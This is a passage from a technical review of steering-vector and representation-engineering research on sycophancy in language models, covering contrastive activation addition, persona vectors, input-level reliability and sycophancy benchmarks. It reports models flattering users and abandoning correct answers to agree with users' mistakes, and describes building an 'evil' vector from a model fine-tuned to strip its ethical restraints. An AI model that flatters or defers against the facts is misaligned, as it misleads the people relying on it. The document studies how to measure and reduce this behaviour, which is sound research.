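Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named this line of work and set its general aim in *Representation Engineering*. They proposed a top-down approach that starts with a high-level concept, such as honesty, and looks for a matching pattern across a population of neurons. They contrasted this with mechanistic work, which builds up from neurons and circuits. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the approach into two steps, reading a representation and then using it to control the model.

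To find a direction for a concept, Zou and colleagues show the model a set of texts, typically between 5 and 128, and ask how much of the concept each one contains. They record the activation at the last token of the question. For a behavior such as honesty, they use a pair of prompts, one that calls for the behavior and one that doesn't, and record activations throughout the response. They then take the differences between paired activations and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the axis along which those differences vary most, which they call the "reading vector".

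PCA can give a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose every difference vector has 2 as its first coordinate, and the second coordinate is 3 in half of them and −3 in the other half. The mean is (2, 0). PCA subtracts the mean of its data, which would erase a shift common to every pair, so for behaviors Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference. If the reversals fall evenly on both halves, the variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second. PCA would therefore return the second coordinate, on which the two sets have the same average.

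Zou and colleagues also call for four kinds of evidence that a direction represents a trait. Activity along the direction should track the trait accurately, strengthening or suppressing that activity should change the behavior, removing it should disrupt the behavior, and restoring it should bring the behavior back. Most of their own experiments tested the first or second of these.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, focused on steering seven behaviors, including sycophancy. Earlier work on activation addition had used a single pair of prompts. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and used the mean difference in activations instead of PCA. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters. In one question, a user who is a committed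 Sikh asks which statement the assistant agrees with more. Option A calls Sikh teachings essential for spiritual fulfillment, and option B calls them one noble path among others. The researchers append A to one copy of the question and B to the other, and record the activation at that letter.

A single letter can carry this much information because the model has already processed the options. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue after either letter, it usually justified that answer. The letter itself also affects the activation, but if the sycophantic option is A in half the questions and B in the rest, this effect cancels in the average. In early layers, activations clustered only by letter. About a third of the way through the network, they also began to cluster by whether the answer showed the behavior. Steering Llama 2 7B worked best around layer 13.

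The researchers built the sycophancy vector from 1,000 question pairs and tested it on 50 other questions. The paper reports consistent steering for every behavior, but in the 13B model, both adding and subtracting this vector made the sycophantic answer less likely. Its average probability was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 after adding the vector and 0.56 after subtracting it. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, adding its vector raised the average probability from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45.

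As expected, adding the sycophancy vector made the 7B model's free-form answers more sycophantic, and subtracting it made them less so. GPT-4 rated the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 10, and the average was 0.26 after subtraction, 0.58 without steering and 1.26 after addition. When the vector was added at twice that strength, the model called eating only dessert "a great idea". The vector evidently captured something related to agreement, though its average effect was small on this scale.

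### Persona vectors

Contrastive activation addition requires a suitable set of multiple-choice questions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a procedure that needs only a trait's name and description, and called the resulting directions persona vectors. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A capable language model writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it. The model also writes a rubric for a judge and 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, half for building the vector and half for testing it.

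The model under study then answers the 20 extraction questions under each of the ten prompts, producing 200 responses. The researchers average its activations over the tokens of each response, and the persona vector is the difference between the means of the two groups. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe filtering the responses before averaging. A judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only those that pass on both.

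This procedure uses whole responses that the model wrote, so it can capture tone and phrasing as well as the choice between two options. But the two groups of responses may also differ in length, enthusiasm or formality, and the subtraction keeps any consistent difference, even if it is unrelated to the trait.

Researchers usually choose the layer by testing which one steers best. Feng and colleagues tested vectors for ten personality traits at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B. The average trait score was 50.5 out of 100 when they steered at layer 5, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. The score for carelessness was 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25, so a usable direction could look useless if tested at the wrong layer. Some studies reuse earlier choices instead of searching. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) steers sycophancy at layer 20 of 28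 in Qwen2.5-7B, and at layer 34 of 48 in a larger model to match that relative depth.

### An audit of 53 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the procedure to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits include the manner of a clinician or a primary-school teacher, the conduct of an AI agent, and general traits such as sycophancy and sarcasm. For each trait, they added up to 2.5 times its vector at several layers, and a judge scored the responses from 0 to 100.

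A trait counted as natural if its average score was at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with steering at full strength. It counted as steerable if its score started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. All other traits counted as intractable, including any for which the procedure could not produce a usable vector.

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 24 | 29 |
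| Steerable | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | 1 | 6 |

Sycophancy was steerable in both models. In gpt-oss-20b, its score rose by an average of 32.7 points across layers, the fourth-largest gain of any trait. The score for excessive validation, a related trait on the clinician list, rose by 35.0 points. All nine traits of AI agents, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models.

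A natural trait can have a direction even if adding its vector barely raises its score, because a trait that already scores 95 can rise by only 5 points. Feng and colleagues also subtracted their vectors, which can reveal an effect on traits that already score high. In Qwen2.5-7B, calmness scored 96.1 without steering and 96.6 after they added its vector, but it fell to 54.8 after they subtracted it. Zeng and colleagues did not test negative multiples systematically, so we can't tell from their audit how far natural traits depend on the directions they found.

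A model can still have a direction for a trait labeled "intractable". For example, gpt-oss-20b refused to answer as an evil assistant, which left no examples to average. Zeng and colleagues then built an evil vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to remove its ethical restraints. When they added this vector to the original model, the average evil score reached 61.6 at the best setting.

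The audit's main weakness is the lack of a comparison with random vectors of the same length, so some of the gains might come from disturbing the model in general. Also, gpt-oss-20b judged its own responses as well as those of Qwen3-8B. On three traits, including sycophancy, its scores followed a similar pattern to those of GPT-4.1-mini when both judged a third model.

### Directions in pretraining

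Language models learn to predict text from a large corpus during pretraining, and only afterwards learn to behave as assistants. A sycophancy direction could form during pretraining or, perhaps more intuitively, during later preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between answers. To find out when such directions appear, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. A model at that stage doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex who had the trait and asked the model to continue a story about him.

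The researchers could extract working directions after only 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may exist even earlier, since the method requires a model fluent enough to write coherent examples. The traits developed at different rates. Steering toward evil reached its full effect early, while steering toward humor still had little effect by the end of pretraining. The researchers found similar results in Apertus-8B, whose earliest available version had completed 1.4% of its pretraining.

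Vectors from these early versions also steered the finished chat model, so preference training did not have to create a sycophancy direction. It could still change how readily the direction affects the model's behavior. In OLMo-3, steering toward sycophancy had a larger effect after training on example conversations and a smaller effect after training on preferred and rejected answers.

However, the direction later changed. At the earliest usable point, the cosine similarity between a trait's vector and its final form was about 0.3, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. This is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. But only about 30% of a step along the early vector runs in the final direction. The early vector may work because that share is enough, or because the rest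 of the step also promotes the trait.

The examples used to extract the vectors also changed. A judge labeled the sycophantic texts for emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's premise. Emotional validation was rare throughout, and indirectness became less common as OLMo-3's pretraining continued, though not in Apertus. The mix of these behaviors depends partly on the extraction prompts, so two vectors with the same label can represent different mixes. These labels don't show whether each form of sycophancy has its own direction.

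### Which parts of the model write the direction

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so a trait's vector for the whole stream is the sum of the trait's vectors for each component's output. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used this property in *Steering at the Source* to trace where persona vectors come from. They studied sycophancy and five other traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

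In Qwen, the direction in the residual stream changed abruptly after the attention step of layer 20 and then stayed nearly constant. Feng and colleagues' steering also worked best at that layer. In Llama, the change came at layer 14. An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. Izawa and colleagues scored each head by the dot product of its contribution with the vector for the whole attention step. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six traits.

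Izawa and colleagues then set high-scoring heads to zero while a system prompt told the model to adopt a trait. In Qwen, removing such heads from layers 20, 15 and 19 sharply reduced the trait, but removing random heads did not. The responses stayed coherent, and scores on a general knowledge test remained stable. These results are good evidence that the heads help the model follow an instruction to adopt a trait. They are weaker evidence about sycophancy that appears without an instruction, which the team did not test by removing heads. Because all six traits use the same heads, removing them also wouldn't target sycophancy alone. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers.

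Steering through the three heads usually did less damage than steering the whole residual stream. Strong steering of the stream made responses incoherent, though scores on the knowledge test hardly changed. Steering through the heads gave the best balance between changing the trait and keeping responses coherent in 20 of 24 combinations of model, trait and steering direction. Amplifying sycophancy in Llama was one of the exceptions.

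### Overlap and combination

Whether a researcher can set several traits separately depends on how much their directions overlap. Adding α*u* to an activation, where *u* is one trait's direction, changes the activation's score on another trait's direction *v* by α(*u* · *v*)/|*v*|, which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles.

Feng and colleagues describe their ten personality vectors as approximately orthogonal, although some overlap, such as those for nervousness and carelessness. In one test, they added the outgoing vector at a fixed strength and varied the strength of the compassion vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1, so at least those two traits could be controlled almost independently.

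Zeng and colleagues tested combining traits on a larger scale, using all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they added both vectors at 2.5 times their normal size and compared each trait's score with the best score it had reached alone. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs. In 67 pairs, one stayed strong and the other fell by more than 20 points. In the remaining 40, including evil and sycophancy, both traits were steerable and both fell by more than 20 points.

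Overlap between vectors did not explain which pairs failed. The average cosine was 0.13 for pairs that combined well, −0.02 for pairs in which one trait dominated, and 0.24 for pairs in which both traits fell. The total size of the intervention may matter more. The sum of two equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.24 is about 1.6 times as long as either vector. Feng and colleagues used smaller multiples, so their results may be compatible with these.

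Other studies disagree about whether trait directions are independent. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* reports that Bhandari and colleagues found that Big Five steering directions depend on one another. It builds a direction for each combination of traits directly, without assuming that the separate vectors add up to it. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) removes from each of three empathy vectors the part that the other two can reproduce, then measures steering again with the remainder. If the steering effect disappeared, the shared part would have been responsible for it.

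A set of named vectors may also contain fewer distinct directions than names. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) built eight vectors for roles in reasoning, such as planner and verifier. Across four models, the eight vectors were equivalent to about two to four independent directions. Scores on these vectors helped predict whether the model's answer would be correct, but scores on random directions did about as well. Researchers therefore need to compare a trait score with scores on random directions before crediting its predictions to the trait.

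### What the average discards

A difference of means, *v*, describes the two sets of text it was computed from, even when a researcher applies it to a single response. If both sets have the same mix of topics, *v* is the average of each topic's difference, weighted by how common the topic is. Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy questions concerned opinions about politics and language research, so their vector gives no weight to flattery of a user's essay. Adding essays to the examples would change the vector without changing the model.

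This distribution usually differs from the one on which researchers want to explain the trait. The persona-vector procedure instructs the model to be sycophantic, and the filter discards the responses in which it isn't. The calculation doesn't use how often the model is sycophantic without such instructions. Two models could yield the same vector even if one flatters users in 1% of ordinary conversations and the other in 90%, so the vector alone cannot explain that difference.

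Averaging also hides how the examples differ from one another. The vector (2, 1) could come from at least three different sets of pairs, which can be distinguished only by looking at the individual examples. The pairs might all differ by exactly (2, 1). They might be an even mix of opinion questions that differ by (4, 0) and essays that differ by (0, 2), in which case adding (2, 1) would give each kind of prompt half of its own shift and half of the other's. Or nine pairs in ten might show no difference, while the tenth differs by (20, 10).

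## Does a trait direction work the same way on every input?

Because a trait direction averages over many examples, adding it to a model's activations can strengthen the trait on some inputs and weaken it on others. Suppose steering toward sycophancy raises the rate of sycophantic answers by 10 percentage points on average. The rate might rise by 10 points on every prompt, or it might rise by 30 points on 60% of prompts and fall by 20 points on the other 40%, which gives the same average (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10). A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that the direction promotes sycophancy in general, even though in the second case it reduces sycophancy on 40% of prompts.

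### Steerability of a single input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study this variation input by input. They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them about a model's persona, beliefs or attitudes, and built a vector for each by contrastive activation addition. To measure how far a model leans toward the trait on a question *x*, they used logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

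*m*(*x*) = logit of the answer that shows the trait − logit of the answer that doesn't

This difference, *m*, equals the log-odds of the trait answer against the other one. The researchers measured it while adding seven multiples of the vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the steerability. For example, if *m* is −1 at a multiple of −1 and 3 at a multiple of 1, the slope is 2. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the trait answer less likely, and the input is called anti-steerable.

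Every dataset contained a wide range of slopes, including negative ones, and in several of them almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. The slopes for corrigibility formed a single cluster around a high value. The slopes for preferring small immediate rewards over larger delayed ones formed two clusters, so few questions had a slope near the average.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured how *m* changed when they added the vector once. *m* fell instead of rising on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. A fall in *m* doesn't always change the answer. If *m* falls from 5 to 4, the model still prefers the trait answer by about 98% to 2%.

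Better training examples did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, some of which added instructions or worked examples to make the behavior clearer. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, but each left between 29% and 43% of questions anti-steerable. Braun's longer account of this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports that the effects of two formats on individual questions were sometimes negatively correlated. Whether a question is anti-steerable therefore depends on the vector as well as the question.

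### Answer letters and changed prompts

Some of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced the training examples so that A and B, or Yes and No, stood for the trait equally often. Yet the vectors still worked better when the trait answer had a particular letter or word. Suppose adding a vector raises *m* by 1 because of the trait, but also favors "Yes" over "No" by 1.5 on every question. Then *m* rises by 2.5 when "Yes" shows the trait and falls by 0.5 when "No" does. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average effect is a gain of 1, even though half of the questions are anti-steerable.

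Balancing the examples can't guarantee that the vector will affect later layers equally for both answers. The corrigibility vector worked better when the trait answer was B, while the vector for a self-awareness dataset worked better when it was A. Format explained much of the variance in steerability in some datasets, but in others most of the variance remained unexplained.

Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on changed prompts. They added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, in the system prompt or in the user's message, and steered with a vector from a different version of the prompt. Steering usually worked well under the changed prompts on datasets where it had worked well under the original ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. But on average, steering had less effect after the change, particularly in Qwen.

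Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The correlation between the difference in behavior and transfer success was only −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. Still, the pattern points to a practical problem, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do.

### What predicts an uneven effect

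Steering tended to work well on the same datasets in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that its success depends largely on the behaviors or the questions, and less on the particular model. Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations used to compute each vector. When the differences between paired activations pointed in nearly the same direction as their mean, the vector had a larger average effect and fewer questions were anti-steerable.

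Even in the best datasets, the individual differences were far from complete agreement. Braun divided their average length by the length of their mean, a ratio that would be 1 if they all pointed the same way. It was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. The inverse of this ratio is the average cosine similarity between the differences and the vector, weighted by the length of each difference, so that average was about 0.5 in the best datasets and below 0.25 in the worst. Disagreement also makes the vector shorter, because opposing parts cancel. Adding the vector once then pushes the model less, which could explain some of the weaker effects but not those in the wrong direction.

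Reliability also depended on how well the vector separated activations with the trait from activations without it. Braun measured this with the discriminability index *d*′, the distance between the two group means along the vector divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. If both groups follow a bell curve, about 2% of each group falls on the wrong side of the midpoint when *d*′ is 4, and about 31% when it is 1.

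Other linear classifiers separated the groups almost completely, even in datasets where steering worked poorly. But the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on, and each activation had 4,096 dimensions. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random, so this result doesn't show that there is a better direction than the difference of means.

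The broadest comparison comes from Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, who tested six models on 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |*v*|² / (total variance with the trait + total variance without it)

For a vector (2, 1), |*v*|² is 5. If each group's variance, summed over all dimensions, is also 5, the ratio is 0.5. The table compares this ratio with three other measures. Manifold capacity is higher when the two groups stay separable in fewer randomly chosen dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the individual differences occupy.

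| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Average cosine with the vector | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

With all models pooled, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounted for about 58% of the variance. A researcher can calculate the ratio before steering anything and use it as an early warning that a vector may not work. However, steerability here is the slope for a whole dataset, so the ratio predicts how well a vector will work on average but doesn't identify the inputs on which it will have the opposite effect.

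Separability also predicts how well steering works on tasks other than persona questions. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports rank correlations between the two of 0.89 to 0.95 on synthetic data, film-review sentiment and the logical relation between sentences, with 35 to 69 models tested on each.

To find out why these measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known trait direction and other features mixed in as noise. The difference of means tended to match the true direction more closely when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A low ratio may therefore mean that the vector has largely missed the trait. But the simulation assumes that a trait has one true direction, so it can't show whether sycophancy has one.

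### Where a single direction fits poorly

If a trait has no single direction, even an exactly measured difference of means can mislead. Suppose that on 60% of training pairs the activation with the trait differs from the one without it by (3, 1), and on the other 40% by (−2, 1). The mean difference is (1, 1). Its cosine with the larger group's difference is 0.89, so steering should work well there, but its cosine with the smaller group's is −0.32. If the model's answers on each group depend on that group's own direction, adding the mean vector weakens the trait on 40% of inputs. More data would not help. The average cosine, about 0.41, would hide the conflict, but a histogram of the individual cosines would show it.

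A concept can also be present in the activations in a form that a difference of means can't use. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied 24 simple concepts, such as which continent a place belongs to, each with two one-word answers. Billa applied the model's final output step to the activations at every layer, a technique called the logit lens, and measured how often the correct word ranked first. Across five models, steering tended to have a larger effect on concepts whose best accuracy at any layer was higher (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91).

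Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to recover the answers. In Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy on questions about capitals was 100%, compared with 28% for the logit lens at its best layer. At one layer near the middle of the model, the network recovered more than 70% of answers in each of five broader families of questions, while the logit lens recovered none. Steering in the middle of the model had no effect. Billa concludes that the concepts are present there but encoded nonlinearly.

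The logit lens tests only one linear map, so it could miss a concept that lies along a direction that later layers use but the output step does not. Refusal seems to be one example, since Billa could separate it almost perfectly at the middle layer of a small Llama model, where steering worked. Trait directions also often work in layers well before the final ones, so a logit lens failure would be a poor reason to give up on a sycophancy vector.

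How well steering works also depends on the kind of behavior. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering achieved an average trait score of 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting. For imitating public figures, the scores were 51.4 for steering and 89.1 for prompting. The study suggests that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but does poorly at supplying knowledge that isn't active in the context. If so, sycophancy should be among the easier behaviors to steer.

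### Testing both sides of a question

A vector that lowers sycophancy on every test question may still be changing something broader, such as the model's willingness to agree with anything. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests for this by presenting both sides of 25 topics to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in separate conversations. For instance, one user says that the Earth is flat, and another says that it is round. The prompt asks the model to reply as a friend in casual conversation, beginning with yes or no. Buchan sampled 20 answers to each of the 50 statements.

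Presenting both sides also improves the baseline measurement, because it helps distinguish sycophancy from a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than movies, and disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies, so it seems to have a stable preference for books. On cats and dogs, it agreed with whichever animal the user preferred.

The steering vector was the mean activation before disagreeing answers minus the mean before agreeing ones. Where the model had agreed with both sides, adding twice this vector cut agreement by 89%, from 93% to about 10%. Agreement with correct facts also fell, by 20% overall and by 14% for facts that started at a similar level, about 96%. The model became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing happened. A test with only false claims would not have shown this drop, because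 the model already rejected nearly all of them.

Buchan concludes that the vector promotes disagreement in general, but that sycophantic answers are more susceptible to it than factual ones. The lower of a topic's two agreement rates before steering predicted its susceptibility, with a correlation of 0.88, and of 0.84 on 12 new topics. This may partly be a floor effect, since agreement with a statement the model already rejects has little room to fall.

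Buchan takes the similar starting rates as evidence against a uniform push toward disagreement. But rates near 100% can differ greatly in log-odds. A fall from 93% to 10% is a drop of about 4.8 in log-odds. If the model had affirmed a fact 99.9% of the time, the same drop would leave it at 89%. Twenty samples are too few to distinguish 99.9% from 97%, so the vector might shift the log-odds equally for both kinds of statement but fail to reverse the answers that started with the highest log-odds.

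The effect also depended on how the prompt framed the question. Under a neutral prompt without the friendly persona, the model agreed with only 5% of the statements it had readily accepted before, so there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Adding the vector once still reduced agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, while the same dose reduced it by only 3% under the casual prompt. Adding this vector to every conversation would therefore do the most damage where the model needed little correction.

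Other evidence is more favorable to steering. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 3 32B with a sycophancy vector and with vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. They presented it with eight true and eight false claims. With the sycophancy, Skeptic and Judge vectors, its responses contained the correct fact in all 16 cases. But eight true claims are too few to rule out a loss like the one Buchan measured. If steering gave the model a 14% chance of rejecting each true claim, it would still accept all eight about 30% of the time.

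### The mean and the spread

Steering methods with the same average effect can affect the spread of scores across inputs differently. Suppose three prompts score 1, 3 and 5 on a sycophancy direction. Subtracting 3 from each gives −2, 0 and 2, so the mean falls to zero and the spread stays the same. Removing the direction altogether gives 0, 0 and 0. Adding a fixed vector never narrows the spread at the layer where it is added, because it moves every activation by the same amount.

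Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, compared steering with such a vector, which they call dense steering, with two methods that search for a short prompt. RESGA looks for eight tokens that, when added to a question, move the model's activation away from the usual sycophancy direction. SAEGA builds its direction from the 20 SAE features whose activity differs most between examples with and without the trait. Dense steering and RESGA moved the average score toward zero but left a wide spread, while SAEGA's scores clustered tightly near zero.

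A prompt can do this because the model processes it together with each question, so it can shift some activations more than others. RESGA also uses prompts but did not narrow the spread, so the sparse features probably contributed. SAEGA also kept activations closer to those of the unsteered model than dense steering did. About 50 SAE features were active per token in the unsteered model. SAEGA kept this number at 50 to 60, while dense steering raised it above 150.

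The spread in question is a spread of scores inside the model. To see what happened to its answers, Saini and colleagues measured how often each model preferred the option that matched the user's opinion:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Dense steering | 54.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| RESGA | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| SAEGA | 49.8% | 50.0% | 70.7% |

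### Is 50% the right target?

Saini and colleagues count these matches as errors, but they regard an error rate of 50% as perfect neutrality and 0% as systematic disagreement with the user. For example, if each question appears twice, with users who hold opposite views, a model whose answers don't depend on the user's view gives the same answer both times. It matches exactly one of the two users, so its error rate is 50% whichever answer it gives. A higher rate means the model tends to agree with users, and a lower rate means it tends to disagree with them.

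The inference doesn't work in reverse, because a model can reach 50% in several other ways. It can choose at random, always pick option A when the options are in balanced order, or flatter users on half the questions and contradict them on the rest. Saini and colleagues describe SAEGA's result as statistically indistinguishable from "random choice". If the model had a stable opinion before, steering may have removed it along with the sycophancy. Saini and colleagues also note that the sycophantic option was often A in their data, and that some of the prompts they found, particularly with RESGA, contained the letter B. Such a prompt can lower the error rate by making the model more likely to answer B, without affecting deference.

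Kelkar and colleagues flagged a steered model as degraded if its rate fell to about 50% and its logits came close to those under random vectors. At the highest strength, one of their vectors made Qwen repeat the same phrase in a loop. They also asked every question with the answers in both orders, because Gemma 2 27B chose option A 93% of the time.

When a question has a correct answer, a 50% agreement rate is the wrong target. If every user makes a false claim, a good model should agree with none of them. If half of the claims are true, a perfectly accurate model and one that flips a coin both agree 50% of the time. A better target is for the model's probability of choosing each option on a given question to stay the same when the user's view is reversed and, if the question is factual, for the model to also be right.

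### What to report beyond the mean

A histogram of the effect on each input, with the anti-steerable share marked, would show most of what an average leaves out. Logits for a single token have no sampling noise, so even a small negative change in them is real. Rates estimated from sampled answers do have noise. If steering raises the true rate on a prompt from 50% to 60%, the measured rate will still fall about a fifth of the time with 20 answers before and 20 after. A study that counts every such fall as anti-steerable would mislabel many prompts, so it needs more samples or an estimate of how many reversals chance alone would produce.

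Papers should also report results separately for each answer position, prompt type and side of a topic. When a rate is near 0% or 100%, the change in log-odds is more informative than the change in percentage points.

A vector's effect needs to be compared with that of random vectors of the same length. In Qwen 3 32B, Kelkar and colleagues found that random vectors reduced the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91 between vectors. The vectors for critical roles reduced the log-odds by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than that average. In Gemma 2 27B, random vectors had almost no effect, so a control in one model can't replace a control in another.

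A study can also measure how steering affects unrelated text. Billa compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the vector on 50 unrelated prompts, then divides the intended effect by the size of the unintended change. For completing sequences such as the days of the week, the ratio was 1.31 at a late layer and zero at the middle layer, where steering changed the probabilities on unrelated prompts without producing the intended answer.

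## Is sycophancy one trait or several?

If the word "sycophancy" covers several traits, steering against it would have uneven effects. A steering vector built from political opinions might change how often a model sides with a user's politics without changing how much it flatters them. To find out, we need to know which behaviors researchers call sycophantic and whether they share a cause inside the model.

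### What researchers count as sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors they describe along two dimensions. A behavior can respond to the user's position (a claim or opinion) or to the user as a person. It can also be explicit, like open agreement or praise, or implicit, like leaving out a counterargument. The table shows how many papers cover each kind of behavior, and some papers cover several.

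| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: abilities and character | Person: emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

In the most studied form of sycophancy, a model rejects a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake. Only one paper covers how models implicitly respond to a user's abilities, such as by lowering the standard for someone's work without openly praising it. Most of what researchers know about sycophancy therefore concerns open agreement with a stated position.

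Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review. While 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, they agreed much less about which behaviors it includes. They rated 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and differences between the behaviors accounted for only about 18% of the variance in individual ratings. The rest came from some researchers giving higher ratings overall than others, from disagreements about particular behaviors, and from noise.

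The average rating across all the experts had a reliability of 0.96, while a single expert's rating had a reliability of only 0.184. Ye and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the concept is fragmented. But the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.96 for any 106 ratings with that single-rater reliability, so the high figure mainly reflects the size of the sample, and the evidence of disagreement is the low single-rater figure.

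The experts rated explicit and implicit deference to a user's position about equally, at 1.13 and 1.20 on average. For behavior toward the person, explicit forms averaged 1.15 and implicit forms 0.14. Unwarranted praise, for example, scored 1.74, while language that conveys deference scored 0.21. Some of this gap may come from the choice of items. The implicit group included a generally positive tone and simpler language for users who appear less educated, and experts might not consider either sycophantic, even if a model did it openly.

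Chatbot users also seem to perceive sycophancy as more than one thing. According to Ye and colleagues, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) found that perceived sycophancy divides into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and that users dislike these to different degrees.

### Gemini at the top and at the bottom

Two sycophancy benchmarks measure different behaviors under the same name. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers. It counted a case as sycophantic if the challenge changed whether the answer was correct, which happened 58.19% of the time. Gemini-1.5-Pro had the highest rate, at 62.47%, and ChatGPT-4o the lowest, at 56.71%.

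*ELEPHANT* (2025) measures social sycophancy, the excessive preservation of a user's self-image, by comparing advice from eight models with human responses. Some of the questions came from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the human consensus was that the asker had behaved badly, the models' answers supported the asker 42% of the time on average. Gemini-1.5-Flash was the least sycophantic model.

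Ye and colleagues conclude that a model can resist factual pushback and still be sycophantic in social matters, or the reverse. They also cite GPT-5, which OpenAI said it had made less sycophantic in August 2025. In tests with ELEPHANT, it was still substantially sycophantic when users asked for personal advice.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two benchmarks tested different Gemini models and less than six points separated the top and bottom of SycEval's ranking. SycEval's total also combines changes from wrong answers to right ones with changes from right to wrong. A United Nations University summary reports that the first occurred in 43.52% of cases and the second in 14.66%. Ye and colleagues' survey treats a change from wrong to right as the opposite of sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark paper, criticizes SycEval for counting warranted corrections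 and for missing correct answers that come with unwarranted praise.

Some of those corrections may still be deference. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a version of the procedure in which a language model writes the challenges and invents support for them, even when the challenge points to the right answer. A model persuaded by invented support gives the right answer for a bad reason.

Gupta and colleagues describe two other benchmarks. One counts how many rounds of pushback a model withstands, and the other tests whether a user's words override what an image shows. Such scores can show that two behaviors vary separately across models, but not whether the behaviors share a mechanism. For example, two models could have the same mechanism for both factual and social sycophancy, but score differently on factual sycophancy alone because one had extra training against factual errors.

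### Agreement and praise inside the model

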